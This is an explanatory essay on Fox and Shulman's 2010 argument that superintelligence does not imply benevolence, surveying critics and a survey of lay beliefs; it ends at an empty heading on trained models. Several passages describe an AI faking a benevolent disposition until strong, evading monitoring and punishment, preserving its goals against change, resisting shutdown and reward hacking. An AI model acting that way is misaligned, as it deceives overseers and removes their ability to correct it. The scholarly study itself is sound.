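# Joshua Fox on why superintelligence does not imply benevolence

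## Who is Joshua Fox, and what belief was he arguing against?

Joshua Fox is a writer on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and a former research associate of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research nonprofit in the San Francisco Bay Area. In 2010 he and Carl Shulman, who also wrote for the institute, argued against the old and rather appealing idea that enough intelligence brings goodness with it. They held that a machine far more intelligent than humans need not be kind to them. If they are right, the people who build AI cannot rely on intelligence alone to make it good and have to design it to be good deliberately.

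Eliezer Yudkowsky and his partners founded SIAI in 2000. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) describes its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", the runaway process that might follow once machines were smart enough to design smarter machines. By early 2013, SIAI had sold the "Singularity" brand to Singularity University, a school for next-generation technology that outsiders kept confusing with SIAI, and had renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

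Fox told that story in *The Singularity Wars* (2013), which he posted as JoshuaFox on LessWrong, a community website about rationality and AI. He had stumbled on the institute's site in 2005. He had also worked at a software startup where nobody would use the phrase "artificial intelligence", even in-house, because the slump of the early 1990s had discredited it. He wrote warmly but fairly bluntly about the institute. He thought its years of promoting rationality had brought in good recruits but distracted it from AI.

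Fox's page, *AI Risk*, lists his talks at Israeli universities, a 2012 article on superintelligence in the Israeli science magazine *Galileo*, several LessWrong wiki entries and two papers with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The title page of one of those papers, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, gives his institute affiliation.

*Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (Fox and Shulman, 2010) is a six-page paper (456–461) in the proceedings of the eighth European Conference on Computing and Philosophy, held in Munich in October 2010. MIRI counts five papers in the volume as its own, including one on the economics of software minds and another, which Shulman co-wrote, on what would happen if software rather than hardware were the last obstacle to machine intelligence.

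Fox also gave the argument as a talk, and the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon responded to it at the end of the month in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?* (Cannon, 2010). Cannon reports that Fox concluded that nobody should count on benevolence emerging spontaneously in a superintelligence, and that engineers should work carefully to build it in. Cannon agreed completely with this advice but was less sure about the reasoning, because he suspected that the evolutionary pressures that had made humans kinder might also act on a superintelligence.

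### What the words mean

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers defines superintelligence as "intelligence of far greater than human levels". Intelligence here means the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. A chess program can beat every living player and still be unable to organise a wedding, whereas a superintelligence would outdo the best humans at both.

Benevolence means acting for the good of humans, whatever the motive. A plumber who does honest work only because he fears a bad review is benevolent in this sense, at least while he cares about reviews. LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, which Fox edited with others, requires more of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with flexible, general ability at roughly the human level or above. The entry holds that an AGI must have benevolence among its terminal values to be good for humanity.

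A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake. AI Alignment Forum's *Terminal Value*, another entry that Fox helped to edit, contrasts it with an instrumental value, which is only a means. The everyday example from the AI Alignment Forum is a student who studies purely to qualify for a profession. The job is what he is after, and the good grades are a tool for getting it. Nobody would expect such a student to go on revising after he had signed the contract, and this is why the distinction matters so much for machines: an agent has reason to drop a means once it stops being useful. (With people it is often hard to say which is which, since humans cannot fully introspect their own terminal values.)

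Value convergence is the claim that sufficiently intelligent minds come to hold the same, morally good values. Its believers think right and wrong are like a restaurant bill, in that two diners who add it up correctly will reach the same total even if one hoped for a smaller one. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung examines the strongest version, on which a superintelligence *necessarily* has morally adequate goals, for instance because intelligence and the capacity for moral reasoning depend on each other.

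### Hall's argument from human progress

J. Storrs Hall gave the optimistic view one of its fullest statements in his book *Beyond AI*. In its twentieth chapter, *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he writes that forty thousand years ago humans belonged to tribes of a few hundred people that fought their neighbours almost constantly. Human genes have hardly changed since, yet people now live at something close to peace in societies that span a continent. Hall attributes the change to ideas rather than genes, and concludes that humans grew better mostly because they grew smarter. He even calls ethics and science, in a strong sense, the same thing: wisdom that many people have gathered over many generations. On this view, a machine that could absorb more of that wisdom and understand it better ought to become morally better still.

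Hall cites data linking criminality to lower IQ. He also cites World Bank figures from 2006, which put total wealth per head in high-income countries at $439,063, of which $353,339 is intangible (education, institutions, the rule of law). In low-income countries, the intangible part is $4,434 out of $7,532. Hall concludes that lying and stealing are beneficial only in the very short run, and that smarter agents are more likely to notice this. The data are decent evidence about people but weaker evidence about machines, because everyone in the sample has human motives, and neighbours and courts to worry about, and the figures cannot separate the effect of intelligence from the effects of these other influences.

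Hall's better points are about how a machine might differ from a person. Designers could make an AI nice from the start, whereas children start out selfish and have to learn otherwise. An AI could directly inherit the experience of many earlier AIs. It might also live indefinitely, and Hall remarks that "forever is a long time to try to hide an illicit deed". It could lack sexual jealousy, as well as the deference to authority that led ordinary people in Stanley Milgram's 1960s experiments to give what they believed were painful shocks.

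Hall also argues from trade. Suppose you can make eight widgets or four doohickeys an hour, while your neighbour Joe can make only one of either. In an eight-hour day, you make 64 widgets and Joe makes eight doohickeys. You swap twelve widgets for his eight doohickeys, which leaves you with 52 widgets and eight doohickeys. Making those alone would have taken you eight and a half hours. Joe gets twelve widgets, which would have taken him twelve hours. You both gain, although you are better than Joe at making both products. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Hall infers from it that it will still be worthwhile for far more productive machines to trade with humans. The arithmetic is right, but the argument depends on Joe's time and workshop being his own, and on trade being the only way to get at them.

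Hall looks for properties that would keep a machine good after it had rewritten itself many times. Mathematicians call properties that survive a transformation invariants. He argues that an AI that understands economics and game theory is unlikely to see it as an improvement to forget them, or to lose the ability to give others a guarantee they can trust.

Fox takes the dangers of AI seriously. He calls an AI without a conscience a "superhuman psychopath" and thinks it almost certain that someone will build one. He expects corporate AIs to be selfish and military ones to be disturbing in other ways. He concedes that any goal gives an agent a kind of self-interest, since two agents with different goals will each do better by controlling a resource that both can use. He claims only that the good machines stand "a very good chance" of being better moral creatures than humans.

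Hall's argument depends heavily on the setting he expected, in which about a decade would pass between the first general, self-improving AIs and machines significantly more capable than people, with no single group in control. In that world, many agents can recognise one another, and those who cooperate do well by dealing with others who cooperate. He admits that the mechanism could fail if some AIs pulled far ahead of the rest. He also admits that machines more honest and less selfish than humans might decline to deal with humans at all, and he thinks humans would deserve it. This complicates the hopeful reading of his argument, because a highly moral machine may not be a benevolent one.

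### Chalmers's question

Hall's case depends on contingent facts about trade, reputation and long lives. In 2010, the year of Fox's paper, the philosopher David Chalmers raised a more basic question in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* about whether a superintelligence would have morality among its goals simply because it was so intelligent.

He contrasted the views of two eighteenth-century philosophers. David Hume held that a being could want anything, however intelligent and rational it was. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. If Kant is right and rationality grows with intelligence, an explosion of intelligence would bring an explosion of morality, and the resulting machines would presumably be benign. A superintelligence that set out to ruin people would then be making a mistake similar to contradicting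 itself.

Chalmers saw several ways the argument from intelligence to morality could fail. Greater intelligence might not bring greater rationality. Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality that already includes morality and need not grow with intelligence. Intelligence could also constrain an agent's values without making them more moral. Chalmers leaned towards Hume's view, though he did not claim to be certain. He also pointed out that, on the Kantian view, a sufficiently intelligent successor might reject the values its makers had given it because it judged them irrational. That would be welcome if its new values were better, but its makers would have less control. On the Humean view, the makers have to get the values right, and a small mistake could be fatal. If a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, humans would have no reason to expect to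 survive in the long run.

Probably the strongest version of the optimistic case comes from later philosophy. Myers and Everett (2026) lay it out in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* in three steps: moral claims state facts that hold whatever anyone thinks of them; a more intelligent agent finds facts more easily, so it will find these; and any rational agent that recognises a moral reason is motivated by it. Anyone who grants all three should expect a superintelligence to be good. The argument depends most on the third step. Myers and Everett mention the clever psychopath, who can predict and report other people's moral judgments but has no commitment to them. A defender can reply that the psychopath does not really grasp the reasons, but if grasping a reason includes caring about it, it is no longer obvious that a more intelligent agent will grasp more of them.

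### Do people still believe it?

Many of them seem to. The psychologists Myers and Everett ran nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 participants, mostly British, to find out whether lay people accept the orthogonality thesis. This is Nick Bostrom's 2012 claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

In one study, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI. Some were told that experts had rated the character's intelligence as extremely high, others that experts had rated it as very low, and they were asked to take the rating as correct. (A separate group read the same story with ratings of morality instead.) On a seven-point scale, people judged the intelligent characters significantly more moral than the unintelligent ones. The character's described intelligence accounted for about 11% of the variation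 in the morality ratings that other factors left unexplained.

A second study, with 739 people, used a story in which either a new pill takes Tom from very low intelligence to a superhuman level or a breakthrough in machine learning does the same for OmegaAI. Morality ratings rose after the change, by 0.89 points more for OmegaAI than for Tom. This is strange if people are reasoning from what they know of human life. Myers and Everett observe that humans depend on cooperation, so a clever human has reasons to behave well that a machine may lack.

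"Moral" is a loose word, and a smarter machine might well know more about morality, so the next two studies separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence meant understanding norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an act was wrong. Motivation meant wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. The researchers told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the character was working towards. Among 353 people, high intelligence raised ratings of competence a great deal, and it also raised ratings of motivation. When another 362 people read the breakthrough story, their ratings of OmegaAI's motivation rose by about one standard deviation, roughly twice the rise for Tom.

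The competence result is reasonable enough. The motivation result shows almost exactly the belief that Fox and Shulman opposed. People learned that a machine had become better at reaching its goals, whatever those were, and concluded that it would care more about humans.

Readers who know only one fact about a character may rely on it to answer every question. The last study partly addresses this objection. It asked 365 people directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, using a slider from −50 to 50 where zero meant no change. On average, they expected both moral motivation and competence to increase, by almost the same amount for Tom and OmegaAI.

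OmegaAI is fictional, so the studies measure what people expect of it and cannot show whether a real machine would become kinder as it became more capable. They also relied on questionnaires about short invented stories, and people in other countries may answer differently. In the last study, participants expected the smarter OmegaAI to be both more trustworthy and more dangerous. Across the nine studies, higher intelligence sometimes raised participants' sense of danger, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. The effect on trust was more consistent, and it is the one that worries Myers and Everett, because people who think smarter machines become safer by themselves have less reason to demand the work that makes them safe.

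## Why would greater intelligence not make a machine benevolent?

People treat one another decently because they fear the police, want repeat business, benefit from a reputation for honesty, or care about one another. Fox examined these reasons and concluded that a machine far more powerful than humans might have none of them unless its designers gave it one.

The account below reconstructs that argument from two other texts and does not summarize the 2010 paper itself. According to Cannon's outline of Fox's talk, Fox divided benevolence into instrumental (serving some other end) and axiomatic (an end in itself), and argued that superintelligence guarantees neither. The detailed reasoning comes from the second part of *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Yampolskiy and Fox wrote about two years later. They cite Fox and Shulman's paper there only for the claim that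 nobody can assume a superintelligence will tend to obey the law. The other details come from the later paper, and Shulman may not have agreed with them.

Yampolskiy and Fox's argument is about non-anthropomorphic minds, which lack human-like qualities, motives or architecture. They think most possible minds are like this. The human brain and its moral habits evolved in a particular environment, and a new mind would resemble the human brain only if somebody modelled it on one. They accept that early machines with roughly human abilities, and perhaps human-like motives, may behave well enough under law, trade and ordinary morality.

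### Punishment and trade

A direct instrumental motivation is a reason to behave well that rests on expected punishment or reward from others. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An agent has made a deal with some humans and is deciding whether to keep it. Breaking the deal would bring a gain G. There is a chance p that the humans would catch and punish the agent, at a cost L, and it would also lose B, the benefit of trading with them in future. If it cares only about its own gains, it cooperates when

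pL + B > G

With p = 0.9, L = 100, B = 20 and G = 50, pL + B is 110, which exceeds G, so the agent keeps the deal. Now suppose the same agent becomes so capable that it can hide nearly everything it does and make nearly everything it used to buy. The chance of punishment falls to 0.01 and the benefit of trade to 1. pL + B is now 2, so the agent breaks the deal, although its goals have not changed. To make it keep the deal through threats alone, humans would have to raise the penalty from 100 to more than 4,900 and impose it on an agent that can resist.

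Yampolskiy and Fox argue that an AI far more powerful than humans could evade monitoring, resist punishment and do without anything humans had to offer. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes explained how a state gets people to cooperate by enforcing laws on all of them, but a state could do little to enforce its laws on an intelligence far stronger than itself. In LessWrong's wiki entry *Benevolence*, Fox and his fellow editors write that benevolence is useful to an AGI only while humans are roughly as powerful as it is.

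The economist Robin Hanson had taken the opposite view in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). After attending a workshop where two dozen experts mostly agreed that future robots must have the right values, he thought they had missed the big picture. He argued that if you had to leave your country, you would look for a new one that valued your skills, sold good things cheaply and kept theft and violence in check, rather than compare countries' answers to the World Values Survey. Hanson would judge robots the same way. In his view, while robots are not vastly more capable than humans, what they want matters little as long as they get it mainly through trade. Once they are vastly more capable, humans will be like pensioners choosing where to retire. Humans will have few skills to sell, but if the robots respect property rights, human savings should buy a comfortable place in a very rich world.

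Hanson expects the robots to respect those rights because they will use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he points out that some people are already many times more powerful than others and still keep the law, because they fear what would happen if the peace broke down. If robots gain power gradually and respect the law at each step, he sees no more reason for them to exterminate humans than for people today to exterminate everyone over 100. In the illustration, this means humans no longer have to do the catching and punishing, because other robots do it.

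Yampolskiy and Fox quote Hanson at length and reject his step from the early period to the later one, at least for non-anthropomorphic minds. Their answer is convincing for a single machine that outclasses everybody, since it has no other robots to fear, but much less so for evenly matched machines, which would need some law among themselves. Hanson still has to explain why the machines would include humans in that law. Pensioners have votes and grandchildren, and nearly everyone who writes the law expects to be old one day, but no machine expects to become human.

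Much therefore depends on which kind of machine arrives, and Fox and Hanson have a bet on it. Fox describes the question as whether AI, if it takes over the world, will do so as a society of human emulations (working copies of human minds in software) or as AGI that engineers designed from scratch. Emulated people would presumably have human motives, which would make Hanson's analogy with a foreign country much more reasonable.

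*Might law save us from uncaring AI?*, a partial defence of Hanson, concedes that, at first glance, creatures with the power to take humans' property would do so whenever the property, less the cost of stealing it, was worth more than anything the humans could produce with it. Hanson has to overcome this objection, which is also the weak point in Hall's story about widgets and doohickeys. Comparative advantage means that Joe will always have something to sell, but not that his work will be worth more to his neighbour than the land under his workshop.

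One of Hanson's readers raised the simpler difficulty that if people can build robots to value obeying the law, they can presumably give them other values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?* adds that trade is a poor second best anyway, because you would gain far more from the world economy if it wanted above all to please you than you do by trading with it.

In the talk, Fox used the horse as his example of a weaker party. Cannon objected that the animal rights movement is gaining influence, so the powerful do sometimes come to treat the powerless better. That is true, but horses have not become any better at rewarding people or retaliating against them, so campaigners for animals must be acting on some other motive, such as sympathy or principle. Cannon's objection therefore leaves Fox's point about punishment and trade intact, but it is some evidence for a different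 hope, that a mind can come to care about others for their own sake.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) also discusses the hope that greater intelligence would bring benevolence. It cites the philosopher Peter Singer, who describes a circle of moral concern that widened from family and tribe to other nations and races. Extending this pattern to AIs assumes that an AI that knew about morality would act on it rather than on other considerations. The people in Singer's history already had sympathy for somebody, which an AI might not.

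### A character that others can check

In 1986, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that being trustworthy can benefit a person even when it sometimes stops him from taking a profit, provided that other people can tell he is trustworthy. Suppose two farmers have crops that ripen a week apart. Each would gain 10 from the other's help and lose 3 by helping. (These numbers are also invented.) The farmer whose crop ripens first gets help only if his neighbour trusts him to return it. If he is visibly reliable, he gets the help, returns it and ends up 7 ahead. He would be 3 better off not returning the help, but if he were known to be someone who would do that, his neighbour would not have helped him and he would have gained nothing.

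A benevolent disposition is a lasting tendency to behave well that an agent keeps even when breaking trust would benefit it. A machine might be better than any person at proving that it has one. Yampolskiy and Fox observe that an AI designed from scratch could show its source code to reviewers, and that a more intelligent one might find a formal proof of its own benevolence. In a hopeful proposal they take from Hall, weak early AIs need human trust, so they have an incentive to adopt dispositions that humans can verify. Humans keep verifying as the AIs improve, and the AIs still have those dispositions when they become strong enough to break their word without fear of retaliation. The idea is clever because punishment and trade have to work only at the beginning.

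A cheat who passes for a reliable farmer gets the full 10 without giving up the 3. Yampolskiy and Fox say that a superintelligence can likewise do even better if it can signal a benevolent disposition it does not have. Hall's proposal therefore depends on whether the AI's ability to give signals that humans can really check stays ahead of its ability to deceive. If deception gets ahead, they argue, the appearance of a benevolent disposition does more harm than good. Almost any weak AI, whatever it wanted, would also have a reason to look benevolent until it was strong, so its good behaviour while weak is poor evidence of how it will behave later.

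Hall's proposal might still work, since a proof is much harder to fake than a friendly manner. But the humans would have to know that the machine was running the code they had inspected, and that the proof was about the property they cared about. Fox's reasoning leaves open whether they could do this, though it suggests that they would have to work at it and could not just wait for greater intelligence to solve the problem.

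### Caring about humans for their own sake

A machine might also value human well-being as an end in itself (a terminal value). Chalmers asks whether intelligence alone would give a machine this value. Yampolskiy and Fox point to AIXI in reply, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of a maximally intelligent agent.

AIXI receives observations from its surroundings and a numerical reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced what it has seen so far and gives each a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is the program's length in bits, so a program one bit shorter counts twice as much. It then calculates which course of action would bring the highest average reward across these weighted programs, takes the first step, observes the result and repeats the process. This procedure is the same whatever earns the reward, so AIXI would pursue curing the sick or poisoning them with equal skill,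 depending on which was rewarded.

No real computer could run AIXI, since it would need unlimited computing power. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong classes it among "theoretical impractical agents" and argues that physically possible superintelligences could also have essentially arbitrary goals. (The general claim is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis.) A follower of Kant will object that the model keeps the reward separate from the procedure for pursuing it, and so assumes that intelligence and goals are independent. If you believe that real understanding changes what an agent wants, you will say that AIXI is merely very good at getting things. That seems to me a fair objection to the word "intelligence", but it is little comfort, because Fox was worried about machines that are very good at getting things.

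Moral knowledge alone would not make a machine benevolent, just as it does not make a clever psychopath benevolent. Yampolskiy and Fox make this objection to the "Moral Turing Test", which a machine passes if it can predict how humans will answer moral questions.

If intelligence does not determine a machine's goals, it matters what share of the possible goals are benevolent. Yampolskiy and Fox call those that favour human welfare "a tiny part of the space of possible goals". In the part of his talk that Cannon found most interesting, Fox argued that the atoms of the universe can be arranged in a great many ways, and that humans can survive in only a very narrow set of them. This fraction is not the probability that a machine will be benevolent, because designers do not pick goals at random, and people often hit small targets when they aim at them. The argument shows only that someone has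 to make the machine benevolent on purpose, but that is enough to answer anyone who expects benevolence to arise by itself.

### Why a machine would not come round to morality

In the wiki entry *Benevolence*, Fox and his fellow editors say they think a sufficiently powerful AGI that starts with some other goal is unlikely to come to value benevolence in its own right. People sometimes make this moral shift, which the editors trace to Kant, after first valuing benevolence as a means to an end. For the claim about AGI, the editors cite the 2010 paper and a 2008 paper by Stephen Omohundro, so this part of the argument seems to go back to Fox and Shulman.

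Yampolskiy and Fox's reason is goal preservation. An agent considering a change of goal has to judge the change by its current goal. By that standard, almost any change looks bad, because an agent that has stopped wanting something is less likely to bring it about. They borrow an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky. If you offered Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want to kill people and knows that he probably would after taking it.

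A machine that wants only to factor large numbers would refuse a pill that induces love of humanity, because it would do less factoring after taking it. It could understand human ethics perfectly and still refuse. Dung similarly predicts that a superintelligence with final goals that are bad for humanity would usually keep them, regardless of its capacity for moral judgement.

Yampolskiy and Fox allow an exception for an agent that already has a higher-order terminal value in favour of changing its goals. For example, it might want to hold whatever values it would endorse after long reflection. A good argument could perhaps convert such an agent, but the agent would need that openness from the start. Goal preservation also protects good goals as firmly as bad ones, so a machine that began benevolent would have the same reason as Gandhi to refuse the pill.

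Cannon called Fox's position here weak. By Cannon's account, Fox's only reason was that a superintelligence would not have the competing and contradictory goals that change many humans over time. Cannon replied that natural minds and even existing computer programs have competing goals, which adjust their behaviour to the context. He doubted that an inflexible intelligence would qualify as a superintelligence.

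A machine can behave flexibly while its goals stay fixed. A satnav that balances journey time against tolls will pick a different road at rush hour than at midnight, even though its priorities haven't changed. If a machine gives its competing goals fixed weights, the weighted total works like a single goal, and the machine has a reason to protect the weights.

Cannon's objection is much stronger for a mind with no settled weights. Fox and the other editors of the LessWrong wiki entry *Terminal Value* concede that the concept is not usefully applicable to all AIs, and that humans' own terminal values are often contradictory and changeable. A mind like that has no single standard by which to reject a change, so goal preservation cannot rule out its values drifting. But they could drift away from benevolence as easily as towards it unless something steers them, and Cannon suggests the evolutionary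 pressures that made humans kinder. If those pressures worked because humans could help and hurt one another, they would push a superintelligence towards kindness to humans only while humans could still help or hurt it.

### Why indifference is enough

Yampolskiy and Fox give a reason to think that even a superintelligence indifferent to humans would be bad, though it might sound fairly safe. Their point bears on a suggestion that *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) mentions, that only a small subset of AIs are strictly malevolent, so people might get a neutral or beneficial superintelligence by luck.

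More matter and energy help with almost any goal. A machine that factors large numbers could factor more of them with more computers, which need metal, electricity and space. Yampolskiy and Fox argue that an intelligence will consume all the resources it can in achieving its goals, unless those goals specify otherwise. Humans need matter and energy too, and a much more powerful machine will outcompete them for these resources even if it has no hostility toward them.

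The argument that a machine would use all available resources is strongest for goals with no natural stopping point. In the standard thought experiment, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible can always use more wire. A machine whose goal is to make a hundred might stop there, or it might keep building cameras to check its count.

Fox had warned in the talk that a machine with a simple goal could consume what humans value. Cannon's more direct objection was to ask whether a superintelligence could really succeed at winning chess or wars, making money or curing cancer if it destroyed the context that made those pursuits possible. Cannon also asked whether a machine that defeated itself like that was really a superintelligence.

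He is right about money, at least if the machine's goal is more than a large account balance, because money is worthless once nobody is left to accept it. His other examples support him less. A chess machine can play against a copy of itself. A machine whose goal is to win wars needs enemies, but it would harm them. A machine whose goal is that nobody should have cancer could achieve it by killing everyone. A competent machine would preserve whatever its goal required, but many goals do not require human welfare.

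A machine whose goal requires people to be alive may not need them to live well. Yampolskiy and Fox give the example of a machine that maximises happiness by making humans passive and electrically stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains. Most people think happiness is a good goal, and the machine would have to keep humans alive to pursue it. Yampolskiy and Fox conclude that a single desirable value is not enough, and that a safe goal system must account for the whole range of human values at once.

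## Does the argument survive its critics and the evidence from today's AI?

"Superintelligence Does Not Imply Benevolence" claims only that a superintelligence could lack benevolence. To prove this, Fox and Shulman need just one possible example. They do not have to show that most superintelligences would be hostile, or that anyone will build one.

Fox's advice to engineers requires more than the title's claim that superintelligence does not imply benevolence. If a superintelligence without benevolence were as unlikely as a tossed coin landing on its edge, engineers could ignore the possibility. A critic who thinks it is that unlikely can therefore accept the title's claim and still reject the advice.

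### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012) made a much stronger claim in *The Superintelligent Will*. His orthogonality thesis is that a superintelligence could have almost any final goal (his term for a terminal value). If he is right, Fox and Shulman are right too, because many of those goals are not benevolent. But their claim doesn't depend on his. Suppose every superintelligence had to want either human welfare or a longer list of prime numbers. The orthogonality thesis would be false, because most goals would be impossible, but superintelligence would still not imply benevolence.

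Bostrom also argues that his thesis does not depend on Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone. Even if some moral beliefs motivate by themselves, an agent might have other desires strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. You may well call him irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

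Armstrong admits that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". An agent that wants to be much less intelligent will not stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is cannot get much done. He sets such cases aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can have more or less any other goal. Anyone who denies this for some goal, he argues, must believe that a strongly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years could not design an efficient machine that pursued it, and that no course of training or evolution could produce one.

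That is a lot to believe, but Armstrong defends only a weaker claim for machines that people could actually build, which is that high intelligence constrains their goals very little. He thinks the thesis matters to designers mainly as a warning that they must work to give a machine good goals. Fox told his audience the same thing in 2010.

It is hard to tell from citations how much the 2010 paper contributed to this debate. Muehlhauser and Helm cite it once in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), published by MIRI, in a list of nine works supporting the claim that an AI whose goals differ from humans' could be disastrous. They also thank Fox for his comments. They treat the paper as one of several sources for a view that others had already put forward, so this evidence doesn't justify crediting Fox with the orthogonality thesis.

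Muehlhauser and Helm answer Hall directly. They object that his data on crime and IQ are about humans, and they suggest that the optimistic view is tempting because people feel warmly about intelligence and so assume that anyone who has it has other good qualities too. That would fit what Myers and Everett found when they asked people about OmegaAI.

### Does "intelligence" mean two different things?

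In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (not the Lincoln Cannon who responded to Fox's talk) write that Fox and Shulman's 2010 paper used AIXI as its general model of intelligent behaviour. They agree with Fox and Shulman that AIXI and similar systems cannot revise their reward functions. They object to how people use such models to argue that AI could wipe out humanity.

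They reconstruct that argument from two premises: superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control, and any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like a person's but greater, and in the second it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. A general intelligence could presumably consider whether its goals were good, as people do, and change them.

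Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To work this out, it has to reason about far more than the game. They ask why a machine that can reason so broadly would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could have this thought but would not accept it. He points out that greater intelligence makes some conclusions harder to reach, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If a machine's only standard of "better" is winning more games of Go, the claim that something else matters more is false by that standard. Goal preservation would also give the machine a reason to refuse a new goal.

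Häggström allows some exceptions. Suppose a stronger AI demands that a paperclip-making machine adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It offers the machine a permanent heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it agrees, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the machine refuses. The machine would rewrite its own goal for the sake of paperclips, so goals can change without any moral insight.

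The reply works well for a machine with a single fixed goal. Häggström admits that it is slightly circular, since it assumes that highly intelligent machines can have such stable goals, which is part of what he is defending. He suggests that humans rethink their goals because they are confused about what they want, not because they are especially intelligent. He may be right, but a machine could be confused in the same way.

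Müller and Cannon's criticism has only a limited effect on Fox's argument in any case, because he meant instrumental intelligence, which they accept can go with any goal. They doubt that a machine with this kind of intelligence could get beyond human control, but they still expect that a highly capable one could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Could a machine learn its way to ethics?

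Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, accepts many of Bostrom's assumptions but tries to reach a happier conclusion. He starts with how hard it is to define a paperclip. Do staples count? Does a clip count if it is 20 nanometres long, or if it would snap on first use? No programmer could settle every such question in advance, so a machine with even a slightly abstract goal has to learn what its goal is.

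Learning normally needs a standard. A machine can learn a better way of mining ore because the ore serves a further purpose, and a method that yields less ore is worse. A final goal has no further purpose to test it against, since any such purpose would be the real final goal. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard instead. The machine adjusts its beliefs and its possible readings of the goal until they fit together as well as they can, and it treats none of them as beyond revision.

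Petersen then argues that a search for coherence will lead the machine to consider other people's goals. A machine with long-term plans has to treat its future self's projects as its own. Because anyone can copy software, it will find no sharp line between its future self and a copy or descendant that pursues the same goal. The same continuity extends back to its designers, who gave it the goal. It can work out that they wanted clips to hold paper together and did not want to become clips themselves. The designers' purposes in turn grew out of other people's purposes. A machine that tries to fit everybody's goals together to settle its own is, in his view, more or less doing ethics.

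The argument's weak point is the step from a machine's descendants back to its designers. A machine has a reason to care what its successors want, because they will carry on its work. But it can use its designers' wishes as clues to what its goal means without sharing those wishes. A tenant may study a lease to find out what his landlord meant by "pets" and still want a dog that the lease forbids. Engineers could perhaps build a machine that treated its designers' intentions as the final word on its goal, but then they would have made it good on purpose, as Fox asked.

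Petersen acknowledges limits to his case. If an engineer could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the size, the machine would have nothing to learn and people "would still be in serious trouble". His personal estimate of the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical is about 30%, and he agrees that people should tread very carefully.

### What if there are moral facts?

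Häggström concedes that most of his reasoning would fail if all three steps of the argument Myers and Everett lay out were true: moral facts exist (moral realism), a sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes it act on them (a strong form of moral internalism). A paperclip machine would then learn that turning people into paperclips is wrong, and stop. He calls the combination of all three a "Tall Order" and doubts it, but does not think anyone has ruled it out.

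These are respectable views among philosophers. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two views were independent, roughly 27% would accept or lean towards both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably smaller.

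Dung argues that a superintelligence could be bad even if the strongest kind of internalism is true, on which anyone who sincerely judges that an act is right is motivated to do it. He says internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of what a clever machine will do. If a club counts people as members only while they pay their subscriptions, then every member pays, but it does not follow that everyone who walks in will pay. Similarly, a machine might write excellent ethics papers, state that killing is wrong and go on killing. A strong internalist would say that the machine had never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

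This answer is convincing if a machine can have all the useful knowledge without the motivation. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's contrary suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may have a common root. If so, engineers could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its general intelligence. A bad superintelligence would still be possible, but it might be rare, so Railton's idea challenges Fox's advice more than his claim that superintelligence does not imply benevolence.

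Dung replies that skill at moral reasoning differs from having moral goals. He also points to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Developers can train such a system on more or less any reward, including a silly one. Some game-playing programs have learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether developers could choose the reward so freely when training a superintelligence, with its very broad abilities. If they could not, its abilities would partly limit its goals.

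Even if the Tall Order were true, it might not help humans. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of what would follow if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. Human brains turn matter into pleasure inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would replace them with something more efficient, and would therefore not be benevolent towards humans. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe would be used to maximise pleasure.

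### What do trained models show?

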